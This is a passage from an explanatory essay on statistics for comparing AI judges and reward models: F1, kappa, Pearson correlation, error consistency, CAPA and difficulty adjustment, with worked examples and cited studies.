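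Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models from several base models. Some learned from 270,000 preferences collected for the open Tulu models and labelled by GPT-4o, others from 80,000 preferences that a group called Skywork selected from existing datasets, and some from both. The table gives scores on two of the benchmark's six parts. One tests factual accuracy, and the other, Ties, uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

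| Base model | Factuality, Tulu data | Factuality, Skywork data | Ties, Tulu data | Ties, Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 74.3 | 62.9 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 75.4 | 62.5 | 69.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 69.1 | 60.6 | 62.4 | 56.0 |

On factual questions, changing the training data moves a reward model's score by 8.5 to 12.9 points, while changing the base model moves it by at most 6.3. On Ties, which uses questions with several good answers, changing the data moves the score by 1.4 to 6.4 points, and the best and worst base models are 13 to 15 points apart. A researcher's choice of questions therefore affects whether labels or base models appear to have more influence on reward models.

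These scores don't show whether two reward models were wrong on the same items. The two datasets also contain different questions, and each score comes from the best of several runs. Even so, the scores are a good reason to report agreement between judges separately for each kind of item.

For this design, two judges have the same base model only if they start from the same released version, not just from versions of the same pretrained model. In the table, Tulu 8B SFT and Llama 8B Instruct both descend from the same pretrained Llama model, yet they score 13 points apart on Ties when trained on the same data. That difference must come from what developers did to the models after pretraining, or from chance variation between runs.

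Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, emphasize the training data more. They trained seven base models, from 350 million to 13 billion parameters, on preferences from a legal-advice forum. They then had the models choose between copies of the same answer that differed only in whether they began with "I am a woman", "I am a man" or neither. An unbiased reward model would choose each copy half the time. The seven models deviated from 50% by an average of 36 to 48 percentage points, out of a possible 50. Llama 2 7B chose the "I am a woman" copy over the "I am a man" copy 90% of the time.

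Kumar and colleagues concluded that the bias came from the data because it appeared with every base model. Huang and colleagues made the same argument, with the labels fixed and the architecture varied, and on its own it has the same gap here. The averages also ignore direction, so two models with equal averages could prefer opposite copies. But Kumar and colleagues also added altered examples to the training data, which reduced the bias. This is much stronger evidence that the data were at least partly responsible.

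Finally, a judge's base model can affect agreement when the test includes answers written by that model or its relatives. Malik and colleagues had their reward models rank answers from eight models to 977 prompts. Each reward model tended to rank answers from its own base model, or that model's close relatives, higher than other reward models did. This held among reward models trained on the same dataset, although training on Tulu's preferences also raised the ranking of Tulu's answers. Two of Huang and colleagues' three judges were built on Vicuna, which also wrote some of the answers in the JudgeLM data. A fairer test would use answers from models unrelated to any judge's base model.

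### Three judges that failed on the same task

The same problem can arise when several judges do badly together. *PoQ-Judge* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained three small judges to score answers without a correct answer to compare them with. TextCNN is a simple network trained from scratch, with about 10 million parameters. MiniLM and DeBERTa are pretrained language models with 22 million and 184 million parameters. All three learned first from 45,000 answers scored by GPT-4, then from 1,400 scored by a small version of GPT-4o.

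The researchers tested them on 150 answers to factual questions and 150 summaries. The standard was how many words each text shared with a reference answer. The Pearson correlations with that standard were:

| Judge | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | 0.545 | 0.119 |
| MiniLM | 0.755 | 0.231 |
| DeBERTa | 0.830 | 0.199 |

All three judges did reasonably well on questions and poorly on summaries, despite their different designs. Tian and colleagues attribute this mainly to using word overlap as the standard, which works for short factual answers but not for summaries, since a good summary can use quite different words from the reference. They add that the training labels may have some of the same limitations, so the judges could also have picked up the same flaw from their shared labels.

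Even a judge trained on excellent labels will look weak against a poor standard. The summary results also don't show that the judges resembled one another. MiniLM's correlation with the standard is 0.231 and DeBERTa's is 0.199, so the correlation between their scores could be anywhere from −0.91 to almost 1. On question answering, where both correlate well with the standard, it must be at least 0.26.

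Correlating the judges' scores with one another would show whether they failed in the same way. To test whether the labels were responsible, researchers would need to train the same three architectures on different scores for the same 1,400 answers, such as human scores, and they would need a better standard for the summaries. If the new judges did just as badly on that standard, the original labels probably weren't the cause.

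## What F1 and Pearson correlation measure between two judges

Huang and colleagues measured how closely judges agreed, using F1 for verdicts and the Pearson correlation for scores. Both measures depend on the test items as well as the judges. Disagreement over a rare verdict can lower F1 sharply, and a wide mix of good and bad answers can raise the Pearson correlation.

### F1 without a correct answer

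F1 deals with one verdict at a time, such as "A is better". Call the number of items on which both judges give that verdict TP, the number on which only the first judge gives it FP, and the number on which only the second gives it FN. (The letters stand for true positives, false positives and false negatives, because F1 usually compares a judge with correct labels.) Then:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

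Swapping the judges turns false positives into false negatives and vice versa, so F1 stays the same. *RLIMS-P*, which describes a tool for finding protein data in research papers, uses this property to compare two human curators, taking one curator's annotations as the standard. F1 can therefore measure agreement when nobody knows the right answers, but two judges that make all the same mistakes will still have an F1 of 1.

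The denominator of F1 is the total number of times the two judges gave the verdict, so F1 is the share of those verdicts that the other judge matched. If each judge gives verdict A 475 times and both give it on 430 items, F1 is 860/950, or 0.91.

With three possible verdicts, there are three F1 scores. Macro-F1 combines them into one number by taking their plain average, so each verdict gets the same weight, however rarely the judges use it. *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* computes macro-F1 over the review panels to which an abstract could belong.

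### A table of 1,000 verdicts

Suppose two judges each compare 1,000 pairs of answers and can say A, B or tie:

| | Second judge: A | Second judge: B | Second judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge: A | 430 | 30 | 15 | 475 |
| First judge: B | 30 | 430 | 15 | 475 |
| First judge: tie | 15 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 475 | 475 | 50 | 1,000 |

The judges give the same verdict on 880 pairs, so their raw agreement is 88%. F1 is 0.91 for both A and B. It is only 0.40 for ties, because the judges gave 100 tie verdicts in total and 40 of those were on pairs that both called ties. Macro-F1 is the average of the three scores, about 0.74.

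Raw agreement is also an average of these three F1 scores, but it weights each one by how often the judges used that verdict. Ties make up 5% of the verdicts here, so their F1 score gets 5% of the weight in raw agreement, compared with 33% in macro-F1. The difference in weighting accounts for the whole difference between 0.88 and 0.74.

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. Two judges who chose A, B and tie at random, but as often as these two did, would agree on 0.475² + 0.475² + 0.05² of the pairs, or about 45%. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.78.

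### Which average Huang and colleagues used

Huang and colleagues don't say which F1 average they used, but their other results suggest macro-F1. On the JudgeLM test, the Vicuna judge that writes its verdicts had an accuracy of 82.44% and an F1 of 71.77 against the labels. The difference rules out micro-F1, which pools the counts for all the verdicts before applying the formula and therefore equals accuracy when every item has exactly one verdict.

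A third option is to weight each class by its frequency in the labels, in which case average recall (the share of each class's items that the judge finds) also equals accuracy. In preprint versions of the study, Huang and colleagues list recall separately for MT-Bench, a test that uses multi-turn conversations. GPT-4's accuracy there was 66.9% and its recall was 62.2%, so the average can't have been weighted by frequency. If the researchers used the same code throughout, the F1 scores in the agreement table are macro-F1 too.

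This makes it hard to work out raw agreement from the table. Suppose two judges each call 5% of the pairs ties and divide the rest equally between A and B. The macro-F1 of 83.27 between the two Vicuna judges would correspond to a raw agreement of 76% if they disagreed only over A and B, or 95% if they disagreed only over ties. On the same assumptions, the 64.96 between GPT-4 and the Vicuna judge that generates text could correspond to a raw agreement as high as 90%. The 18-point gap in F1 might therefore reflect a gap of only five points in raw agreement.

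An extreme case shows how this could happen. One judge predicts A for 475 pairs, B for 475 and a tie for 50. The other matches every A and B but never predicts a tie, and splits those 50 pairs equally between A and B. They agree on 95% of the pairs, yet their macro-F1 is 0.65, about the same as between GPT-4 and the trained judges. GPT-4 can't have behaved quite like this, because a judge that never predicts a tie can't get a macro-F1 above 0.67 on a test with ties, and GPT-4-1106 scored 0.73 against the labels. But it may still have predicted ties on different pairs from the trained judges, and the published figures don't show whether it did.

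Ties may also explain why DeBERTa's F1 on the PandaLM test was only 51.75 when its accuracy was 72.27%. A judge that never predicted a tie would get about those figures if it did equally well on A and B and ties made up around 14% of the labels.

### F1 beside kappa

F1 doesn't subtract chance agreement. If two judges each output A at random on 47.5% of the pairs, their expected F1 for A is about 0.475. For a verdict that each outputs 5% of the time, it is about 0.05. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the three verdicts, so its expected value by chance is about 0.33, provided both judges output any given verdict at the same rate.

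When a verdict is rare, two judges rarely both give it by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is nearly equal to F1. Hripcsak and Rothschild made this point in a 2005 paper on information retrieval, and Evans (2025) gives a numerical example in *F-measure*. Two raters both say yes on 227 items, only the first says yes on 31, and only the second says yes on 50, so F1 is 0.849. If both say no on 192 items, kappa is 0.675, but it rises towards 0.849 as the number of items on which both say no increases.

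The same thing happens in the table of 1,000 verdicts. Reducing the verdicts to "tie" and "not a tie" gives a kappa of 0.37, close to the F1 of 0.40. Reducing them to "A" and "not A" gives a kappa of 0.82, further below the F1 of 0.91.

Hripcsak and Rothschild considered cases where nobody can count the items on which both raters say no. For example, two web searches both leave out an unknown number of pages. Researchers can compute F1 without that count, but not kappa. AI judges give a verdict on every item in a test, so a researcher who has their verdicts can compute both measures.

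Kappa is slightly higher than macro-F1 in the invented table, but it can also be lower. *Reliability and type of consumer health documents on the World Wide Web* had annotators mark health pages as reliable, unreliable or impossible to determine. On one set of pages, two annotators had a raw agreement of 0.77. Their F1 scores for the three classes were 0.87, 0.55 and 0.45, giving a macro-F1 of 0.62, while their kappa was 0.49. About 68% of all the labels in the study were "reliable", so two annotators guessing at those rates would agree about half the time.

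Kappa can therefore be low just because one verdict dominates. *IAA Measures for Classification Tasks*, part of the guide to the text-annotation toolkit GATE, recommends reporting agreement on each category alongside kappa. For two raters, agreement on a category equals the F1 score for that category.

### Pearson correlation ignores a constant difference

For scores x and y from two judges, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the Pearson correlation is:

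r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Pearson correlation (r) uses each score only as a distance from that judge's own average. Suppose one judge gives four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another gives the same answers 1, 2, 3 and 4. The second judge's average is also one point lower, so the distances match and r is exactly 1.0, even though the judges never give the same answer the same score. Shrinking the gaps between a judge's scores by the same factor doesn't change r either, so a judge that gave 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 would correlate at 1.0 with both.

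This matters to a developer who rejects every answer scored below 3, because the first judge would reject one of the four answers and the second would reject two. It may not matter to a developer who only wants to rank answers.

Uneven spacing does lower r. Spearman's correlation avoids this by replacing each score with its rank, and the two can lead to different conclusions. In the first version of their study, Huang and colleagues adapted JudgeLM to score single answers by showing it a reference answer for comparison. On the Prometheus test with the training rubrics, its results against the labels were close to GPT-4's by one measure and well behind by the other:

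| | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.649 | 0.739 |
| GPT-4 | 0.742 | 0.747 |

JudgeLM seems to have ranked the answers nearly as well as GPT-4 did, but to have spaced its scores less evenly. Huang and colleagues report only the Pearson correlation for the comparison of the three trained judges.

### How the spread of the items raises the correlation

Two judges can also correlate strongly because the test answers differ a lot in quality. Suppose each answer has a true level, and each judge's score is that level plus an error. The errors have a variance of 0.25, so they are typically about half a point, and one judge's errors have nothing to do with the other's. Whatever the judges have in common then comes from the levels, and the expected correlation is:

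r = variance of levels / (variance of levels + variance of errors)

If the levels are spread evenly over 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, their variance is 2 and r is 2/2.25, or 0.89. If half the answers are at level 3 and half at level 4, the variance is 0.25 and r is 0.25/0.5, or 0.50. The two tests use different answers, but the judges, their errors and the typical difference between their scores for an answer are the same in both.

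Kim and colleagues wanted the Prometheus data to have equal numbers of answers aimed at each score from 1 to 5, so that a judge wouldn't learn to favour one score. This would give the intended scores a wide spread, with a variance of 2. The test answers came from the same procedure, so their intended scores probably have a variance of about 2 as well.

Answers from real models can be much more alike. Kim and colleagues also trained a judge on data from Flask, a set of instructions answered by 15 models, and found that its scores were extremely skewed towards 5. To get equal numbers of each score, they had to cut 67,500 answers to 30,000.

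The correlations of around 0.96 between Huang and colleagues' trained judges would probably be lower on such answers. If each judge's scores have a variance of 2 and the correlation is 0.96, about 0.08 of that variance isn't shared. Suppose the unshared variance is the same on a new test, but the answers are so similar that the shared variance is only 0.25. The correlation then falls to 0.25/0.33, or about 0.76, even though the judges' scores for each answer differ by as much as before.

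But a wide spread doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Before it was trained as a judge, Llama 2 13B gave scores that correlated at only 0.441 with the intended scores on the Prometheus test with the training rubrics. The trained judges correlated at about 0.96 with one another and 0.63 with GPT-4. The spread can't by itself explain this difference, because GPT-4 graded the same answers. The spread of the intended scores also can't fully account for the 0.96, because the trained judges' scores correlated more strongly with one another than with the intended scores.

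A lower correlation on a new test doesn't necessarily mean that the answers were more alike. The released Prometheus judge with 13 billion parameters correlated with the labels at 0.86 on its own test but at about 0.47 on three sets of answers from real models. On two of those sets, GPT-4 correlated at over 0.92 with its own earlier scores, so there was enough spread for a high correlation, and most of the drop must have another cause. One possible cause is that the labels changed from intended scores to GPT-4's grades. Kim and colleagues point to the instructions, which were shorter and less detailed than those in the training data. On the third set, taken from Flask, GPT-4's correlation with itself was only 0.835, so a narrow spread may explain part of the drop there.

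### Why the two figures can't be compared

Huang and colleagues' trained judges had F1 scores of 83 to 85 out of 100 when choosing between answers and Pearson correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 when scoring them. The higher correlations don't mean that the judges agreed more closely when scoring, because the two measures have different scales. With three possible verdicts, unrelated judges would have a macro-F1 of about 33 out of 100, but if their scores were unrelated, their Pearson correlation would be about 0.

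The table of 1,000 verdicts shows that the two measures can differ on the same data. Counting A as 1, a tie as 0 and B as −1 gives a Pearson correlation of 0.84, while macro-F1 is 0.74. The correlation places a tie halfway between A and B, so a disagreement between A and a tie lowers it less than one between A and B. Macro-F1 counts ties as a separate class with a third of the weight. The difference is larger for the judge that always scores one point lower than another, where the Pearson correlation is 1.0 and macro-F1 is 0.

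Some versions of kappa also count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. If a disagreement between A and a tie counts half as much as one between A and B, kappa for the table rises from 0.78 to 0.82. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* suggests that weighted measures may suit many annotation tasks better, but warns that their values are even harder to interpret. The researcher has to choose the weights, and different weights give different results for the same verdicts.

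### What to report beside them

For verdicts, the most useful addition is a full table for each pair of judges, showing how often each combination of verdicts occurred. With three possible verdicts, the table has nine numbers, and readers can use them to calculate raw agreement, kappa and every version of F1. They can also see which verdicts the judges disagree about. If Huang and colleagues had included such a table for GPT-4 and each trained judge, readers would know how much of the 18-point gap came from ties.

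When judges give scores, researchers should publish how often each judge gave each score. If one judge averages 4.1 and another 3.1, their scores aren't identical, even if the correlation is 1.0. The distributions also show whether the scores were spread across the scale or bunched at one end. Researchers should also publish the share of answers that received identical scores, because two judges can have the same distribution and still disagree about individual answers.

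The correlation within each score level removes most of the effect of the spread. The researcher takes only the answers with a label of 3, correlates the two judges' scores on those, and repeats this for the other levels. The next table returns to the invented judges whose errors have a variance of 0.25, and adds a second pair that share four-fifths of that variance:

| | Levels 1 to 5 | Levels 3 and 4 only | Within one level |
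|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mostly shared errors | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The two pairs of judges look almost equally close across the full range of answers, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.98. Within a single level, the first pair shows no correlation, while the second still correlates at 0.80.

These correlations need a fair number of answers. A test with 1,000 answers spread evenly over five levels has 200 at each, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.14 when the true correlation is near zero. The correlation is also undefined if a judge gives every answer at a level the same score, which can happen when it scores in whole numbers. Answers with the same label are rarely equally good, particularly when the label is only the score that GPT-4 was aiming for. Two careful judges would both notice those differences, so a positive correlation within a level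 can come from real differences in quality as well as from shared mistakes.

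## Removing the agreement that accuracy alone produces

Two judges' accuracy determines how often they must agree, and how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent. Suppose each judge matches the labels on 82 of 100 two-way choices, about the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' trained judges on the JudgeLM test. Each judge is wrong on 18 items. If they are never wrong on the same item, they disagree on 36 and agree on the other 64, so their agreement can't be lower than 64%. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 0.82 × 0.82 of the items (67.24%) and both are wrong on 0.18 × 0.18 (3.24%), so they agree on about 70.5%.

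### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to remove this expected agreement. They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks make mistakes on the same pictures as people do. The measure is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each judge is right or wrong. If the judges' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected from independent mistakes is:

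c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the share of items on which the judges are both right or both wrong, then:

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose the two judges with 82% accuracy agree on 90 of the 100 items:

| | Second judge right | Second judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge right | 77 | 5 | 82 |
| First judge wrong | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

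The observed agreement exceeds the expected 0.705 by 0.195, out of a possible 0.295. Error consistency is the ratio of these differences, 0.195/0.295, or 0.66. The judges share 13 mistakes, where independent judges would share about three.

An error consistency of 0 means that the judges agree as often as independent judges of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they are wrong on exactly the same items. Error consistency can be low even when accuracy is high. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) had 45 vision models name objects from their silhouettes. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the ten people in the comparison, 30 had lower error consistency with people than people had with one another.

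Geirhos and colleagues also compared networks with one another. All had learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and they made similar mistakes whatever their design. The closest pair, at 0.793, came from two different families. This resembles Huang and colleagues' result and has the same gap, because none of the networks had learned from different labels. However, Geirhos and colleagues mention another study that found surprising similarities between networks trained with labels and networks trained largely without them, which suggests that the labels may not be the main cause.

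They also point out that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to use the same strategy. Quicksort and mergesort, two methods of sorting a list, always give the same output but reach it by different steps.

The error consistency of Huang and colleagues' judges is unknown. Under the assumptions used earlier for the JudgeLM test, the F1 of 83.27 between the two Vicuna judges could mean a raw agreement of 76% or 95%. If the two judges never gave different wrong verdicts, their error consistency would be roughly 0.2 at 76% agreement and 0.8 at 95%.

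### What error consistency leaves out

Error consistency doesn't record which wrong answer a judge gave. This makes no difference with two options, because there is only one way to be wrong, but it can matter a lot with more. In one of Geirhos and colleagues' tests, two networks sorted 1,280 altered pictures into 16 kinds of object. Each was right only 18% of the time, and their error consistency was 0.711. Most of their agreement came from pictures that both got wrong, which count as agreement even if one network answered "car" and the other "dog".

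It also ignores confidence. Goel and colleagues note that two models count as disagreeing if they give option A probabilities of 51% and 49%, but as agreeing if they give it 99% and 51%.

Error consistency has a lower maximum when the judges' accuracies differ. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂, agreement can't exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, because the weaker judge must be wrong on some items that the stronger one gets right. If one judge is right on 95% of items and another on 75%, they can agree on 80% at most. They would agree on 72.5% if their mistakes were independent, so error consistency can't exceed (0.80 − 0.725)/(1 − 0.725), or about 0.27, even if the weaker judge repeats every mistake the stronger one makes.

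The ceiling on error consistency would hardly have affected a comparison on the JudgeLM test. GPT-4-1106 matched 84.24% of the labels and the Vicuna judge that writes its verdicts matched 82.44%, so their error consistency could have reached 0.94. On the Auto-J test, that Vicuna judge scored 47.6% and DeBERTa scored 31.7%, so the ceiling for that pair is 0.68.

Error consistency is unreliable when judges are almost perfect. If only one judge makes mistakes, it is 0 however many that judge makes, and if neither makes any, it is undefined. Xu and Gao's fine-tuned judges each missed at most one of 311 logs. Two judges that each missed one log would have an error consistency of 1 if they missed the same log, and slightly below 0 if they missed different ones.

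### Counting identical wrong answers

When there are more than two options, a researcher can take the items that both judges got wrong and calculate the share on which they gave the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared this share with 1/(k − 1), the rate at which two judges choosing at random among the wrong answers would match when there are k options.

That baseline is too low for most judging tasks. Suppose the correct verdict is A, and each judge, when wrong, chooses B 90% of the time and "tie" 10% of the time. Independent judges would give the same wrong verdict on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the items that both get wrong. A better baseline uses how often each judge gives each wrong verdict, calculated separately for each correct verdict. When judges choose between two answers with no ties, there is only one wrong verdict, so the rate of matching errors is always 100% and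 therefore useless.

Accurate judges also leave few items to count, because they are rarely both wrong. Two judges with 82% accuracy and independent mistakes would both be wrong on only about 32 of 1,000 test items.

Goel and colleagues combine the two approaches in a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as error consistency, but calculates both kinds of agreement from the probabilities that the models give to each option:

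c_obs = the average over items of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × the average over items of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, the sum is over an item's options, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the models' respective average probabilities for the correct option. The factor 1/(k − 1) comes from assuming that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

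Researchers who have only the verdicts can set the probability of the chosen option to 1 and the rest to 0. With two options, CAPA then equals error consistency. With three, CAPA also depends on whether the judges gave the same wrong verdict on the items they both got wrong. The table above has 13 such items. CAPA is 0.68 if the judges' verdicts matched on all 13 and 0.26 if they differed on all 13, while error consistency is 0.66 in both cases.

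Goel and colleagues give a small example with probabilities. Two models answer two questions, each with options A and B. The correct answer is A for the first question and B for the second.

| Probability given to A | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Second model | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Both models choose A twice, so they are both right once and both wrong once, and error consistency is 1. For CAPA, the agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.66, on the first question and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.56, on the second, for an average of 0.61. Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so the expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505. CAPA is therefore (0.61 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), or 0.21.

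This low value partly reflects the second model's uncertainty. Even an exact copy of the second model would have a CAPA of 0.09 with the original. Goel and colleagues based CAPA on how often two models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its probabilities, and an unsure model would often disagree with itself. Researchers comparing judges that differ in confidence should therefore also report the version of CAPA that doesn't use probabilities.

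### Correlating the errors in scores

For judges that give scores, the equivalent is to subtract the label from each judge's score and correlate the differences, called residuals. If the label is 3 and two judges give 4 and 3.5, their residuals are 1 and 0.5. Kim, Garg and colleagues did this with the résumé ratings described earlier.

A few extreme items can dominate this correlation. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough estimates of quantities, and the average errors of two models on each item correlated at 0.827. This fell to 0.64–0.67 with methods that limit the most extreme items' influence.

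Residuals can also correlate because both judges avoid high and low scores. Suppose each judge gives, on average, a 4 when the label is 5 and a 2 when it is 1. Both will have negative residuals on the best answers and positive ones on the worst. If the labels are spread evenly from 1 to 5 and the rest of each judge's error is independent, with a variance of 0.25, the residuals still correlate at 0.67. The researcher can remove this effect by fitting a line that predicts each judge's scores from the labels, then correlating each judge's deviations from its own line. In this example, that correlation would be 0.

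### What it means to copy 66% of the answers

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a concrete way to read the number. Imagine that one judge copies another's result, right or wrong, on a randomly chosen share c of the items. On the rest it is right or wrong independently, with the same accuracy as the first judge. The two agree on every copied item and on c_exp of the others:

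c_obs = c + (1 − c) × c_exp

Putting this into the formula for error consistency gives exactly c. In the example with 82% accuracy, error consistency would be 0.66 if the second judge copied 66% of the first judge's results. The judges would agree on those and on 70.5% of the remaining 34%, for a total agreement of 90%.

This doesn't mean that either judge copied the other. Judges that train separately never see each other's verdicts, and many different processes could produce the same four counts of right and wrong answers. For example, each judge could independently follow some third source, equally accurate, on 81% of the items. Both would then follow it on 0.81 × 0.81, or 66%, of the items. Error consistency would again be 0.66, whether that source was a rule learned from shared labels, a habit from similar pretraining text, or just the difficulty of the items.

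Error consistency is also harder to interpret when accuracies differ. For the judges with 95% and 75% accuracy, the maximum error consistency of 0.27 would fit either a weaker judge that copied 79% of the stronger one's results or a stronger judge that copied 20% of the weaker one's. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items on which the reference judge is right half the time, because error consistency then equals the share copied from that judge, whatever the other judge's accuracy.

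### How many items a comparison needs

Klein and colleagues also point out that researchers often report error consistency without a margin of error. They calculate one by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results:

1. From a test of N items, draw N items at random, putting each back before the next draw. Keep the two judges' results for an item together.
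2. Calculate error consistency on the drawn items.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 10,000.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

In their simulations, with a true error consistency of 0.5, this range still spanned about 0.2 at 400 items. It was wider when the classifiers were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With few items, the estimates in those cases also tended to be too low, because in some samples one classifier made no mistakes, which gave a value of 0. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of around 75%, not above 90%.

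The standard large-sample formula for kappa gives these margins for the two judges with 82% accuracy and an error consistency of 0.66:

| Items | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.19 |
| 400 | ±0.10 |
| 1,000 | ±0.06 |
| 5,000 | ±0.03 |

The JudgeLM test has 5,000 items, which would be enough to detect fairly small differences. The PandaLM test has about 1,000, so a difference of 0.05 between two pairs of judges could easily be due to chance. To compare two pairs on the same items, a researcher should calculate both values in each bootstrap sample and record the difference, which is more precise than checking whether the two separate ranges overlap. If the test contains several answers to each question, the researcher should resample whole questions, because judges' mistakes on answers to the same question may be related.

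These margins cover only the variation from the choice of items. To measure the variation from the random seed used in training, the researcher has to retrain the judges with different seeds.

### Hard items make unrelated judges look alike

Error consistency assumes that independent judges are equally likely to be wrong on every item. Real tests mix easy and hard items, and judges tend to fail on the hard ones even if they have no rule in common. In the next example, two judges make independent mistakes within each group of items:

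| | Share of test | Accuracy of each judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 70% | 97% | 94.2% |
| Hard items | 30% | 47% | 50.2% |
| All items | 100% | 82% | 81.0% |

Error consistency is 0 within the easy items and within the hard ones, but 0.36 across the whole test. This effect grows as the items differ more in difficulty. If each judge got 99% right on three quarters of the items and only 31% right on the rest, because those were misleading, their average accuracy would still be 82%, but error consistency would be 0.59.

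Decades ago, software engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 programmers from two universities worked from one specification without communicating. Of the 27 programs, 24 failed at least once, and they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One explanation is that many readers can misunderstand an unclear part of a specification in the same way. An unclear judging prompt could likewise lead judges that share no training labels to make the same errors.

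### Comparing judges on equally difficult items

To reduce the effect of difficulty, a researcher can group items of similar difficulty and calculate error consistency within each group. The difficulty ratings need to come from something other than the two judges being compared. If the researcher rated an item as hard because both judges failed on it, the grouping would hide the agreement the researcher wants to measure.

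Disagreement among human annotators is one way to measure an item's difficulty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, prompted nine models from seven families to classify how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The test used 1,000 items with 100 human labels each and took the majority label as correct. The correlation between two judges' records of right and wrong answers, which equals error consistency when their accuracies are equal, averaged 0.391. Kohli then grouped the items by how much the annotators disagreed and shuffled each judge's mistakes within each group. This kept each judge's accuracy at every level of difficulty but broke any other link between the judges. The average correlation fell to 0.060.

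Human disagreement therefore explained little of the judges' tendency to fail together. But the items that divide people aren't always the ones that models find hard, and items within a group still differ in difficulty. When Kohli used ten groups instead of three, the estimated share of the panel's lost accuracy that came from difficulty rose from 6.8% to 13.5%. Some of the 0.391 may also come from items where the majority label is doubtful.

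For Huang and colleagues' comparison, 0.391 is a more useful baseline than 0. Kohli's judges were prompted and shared no known set of judging labels, yet the correlation for some pairs reached 0.603. An error consistency of 0.66 between two judges trained on the same labels looks much less striking beside that figure, although the tasks and models differ.

A second option is to measure difficulty by how many other models answer correctly. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) used four models, so the difficulty score for any one of them came from the other three. To compare two judges, a researcher would leave both out of the score. The study justified the score by noting that the models tended to be right on the same questions (correlations between 0.40 and 0.52). However, a shortcut shared by all the models could produce the same correlations, and matching items on such a score might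 then remove part of the shared error the researcher was looking for.

*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares models' answers across languages, describes a similar problem. Its difficulty score counted the two answers being compared, so adjusting for difficulty removed part of the difference between right and wrong answers. The researchers therefore treat the adjusted result as a lower bound. For judges, likewise, high error consistency within bands is good evidence of something beyond difficulty, but low error consistency doesn't rule out a shared shortcut.

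Researchers can also avoid bands by fitting a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives the probability that a judge of ability θ is right on an item of difficulty b as 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)). A judge with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance on one of difficulty 1.5. After fitting the model to many judges, the researcher can check whether two of them fail together more often than the model predicts. The model gives each item one difficulty for all judges, so it can't describe items that are hard for one kind of judge and easy for another.

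Results are worth reporting separately for each difficulty band, because the ranking of models can change between bands. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) grouped distorted pictures by how much the distortion lowered human accuracy. Difficulty affected the pattern of people's mistakes much more than the type of distortion did. Vision-language models, which learn from both pictures and text, were the most consistently human-like at moderate and high difficulty, but the other two families of network swapped ranks between those levels. The easiest band usually contains too few mistakes for a reliable estimate, so a test may need many more items there.

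Agreement that remains within a band could still come from the labels, the base models or the prompt. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured one small part of this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true claims from false ones. Two probes normally learned from the same labelled claims. Training them on separate halves of the data instead lowered the correlation between their errors by 0.043 for one type of probe and hardly changed it for the other, so learning from exactly the same items added little to the correlation. But both halves came from the same datasets, so a pattern that ran through all the labels would have affected both probes.

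### Counting shared contradictions without labels

All the measures so far need labels that the researcher trusts, but Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that works without them. The researcher writes pairs of claims in which exactly one claim must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and asks two models about each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims has made a mistake, even if nobody knows which claim is false. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim.

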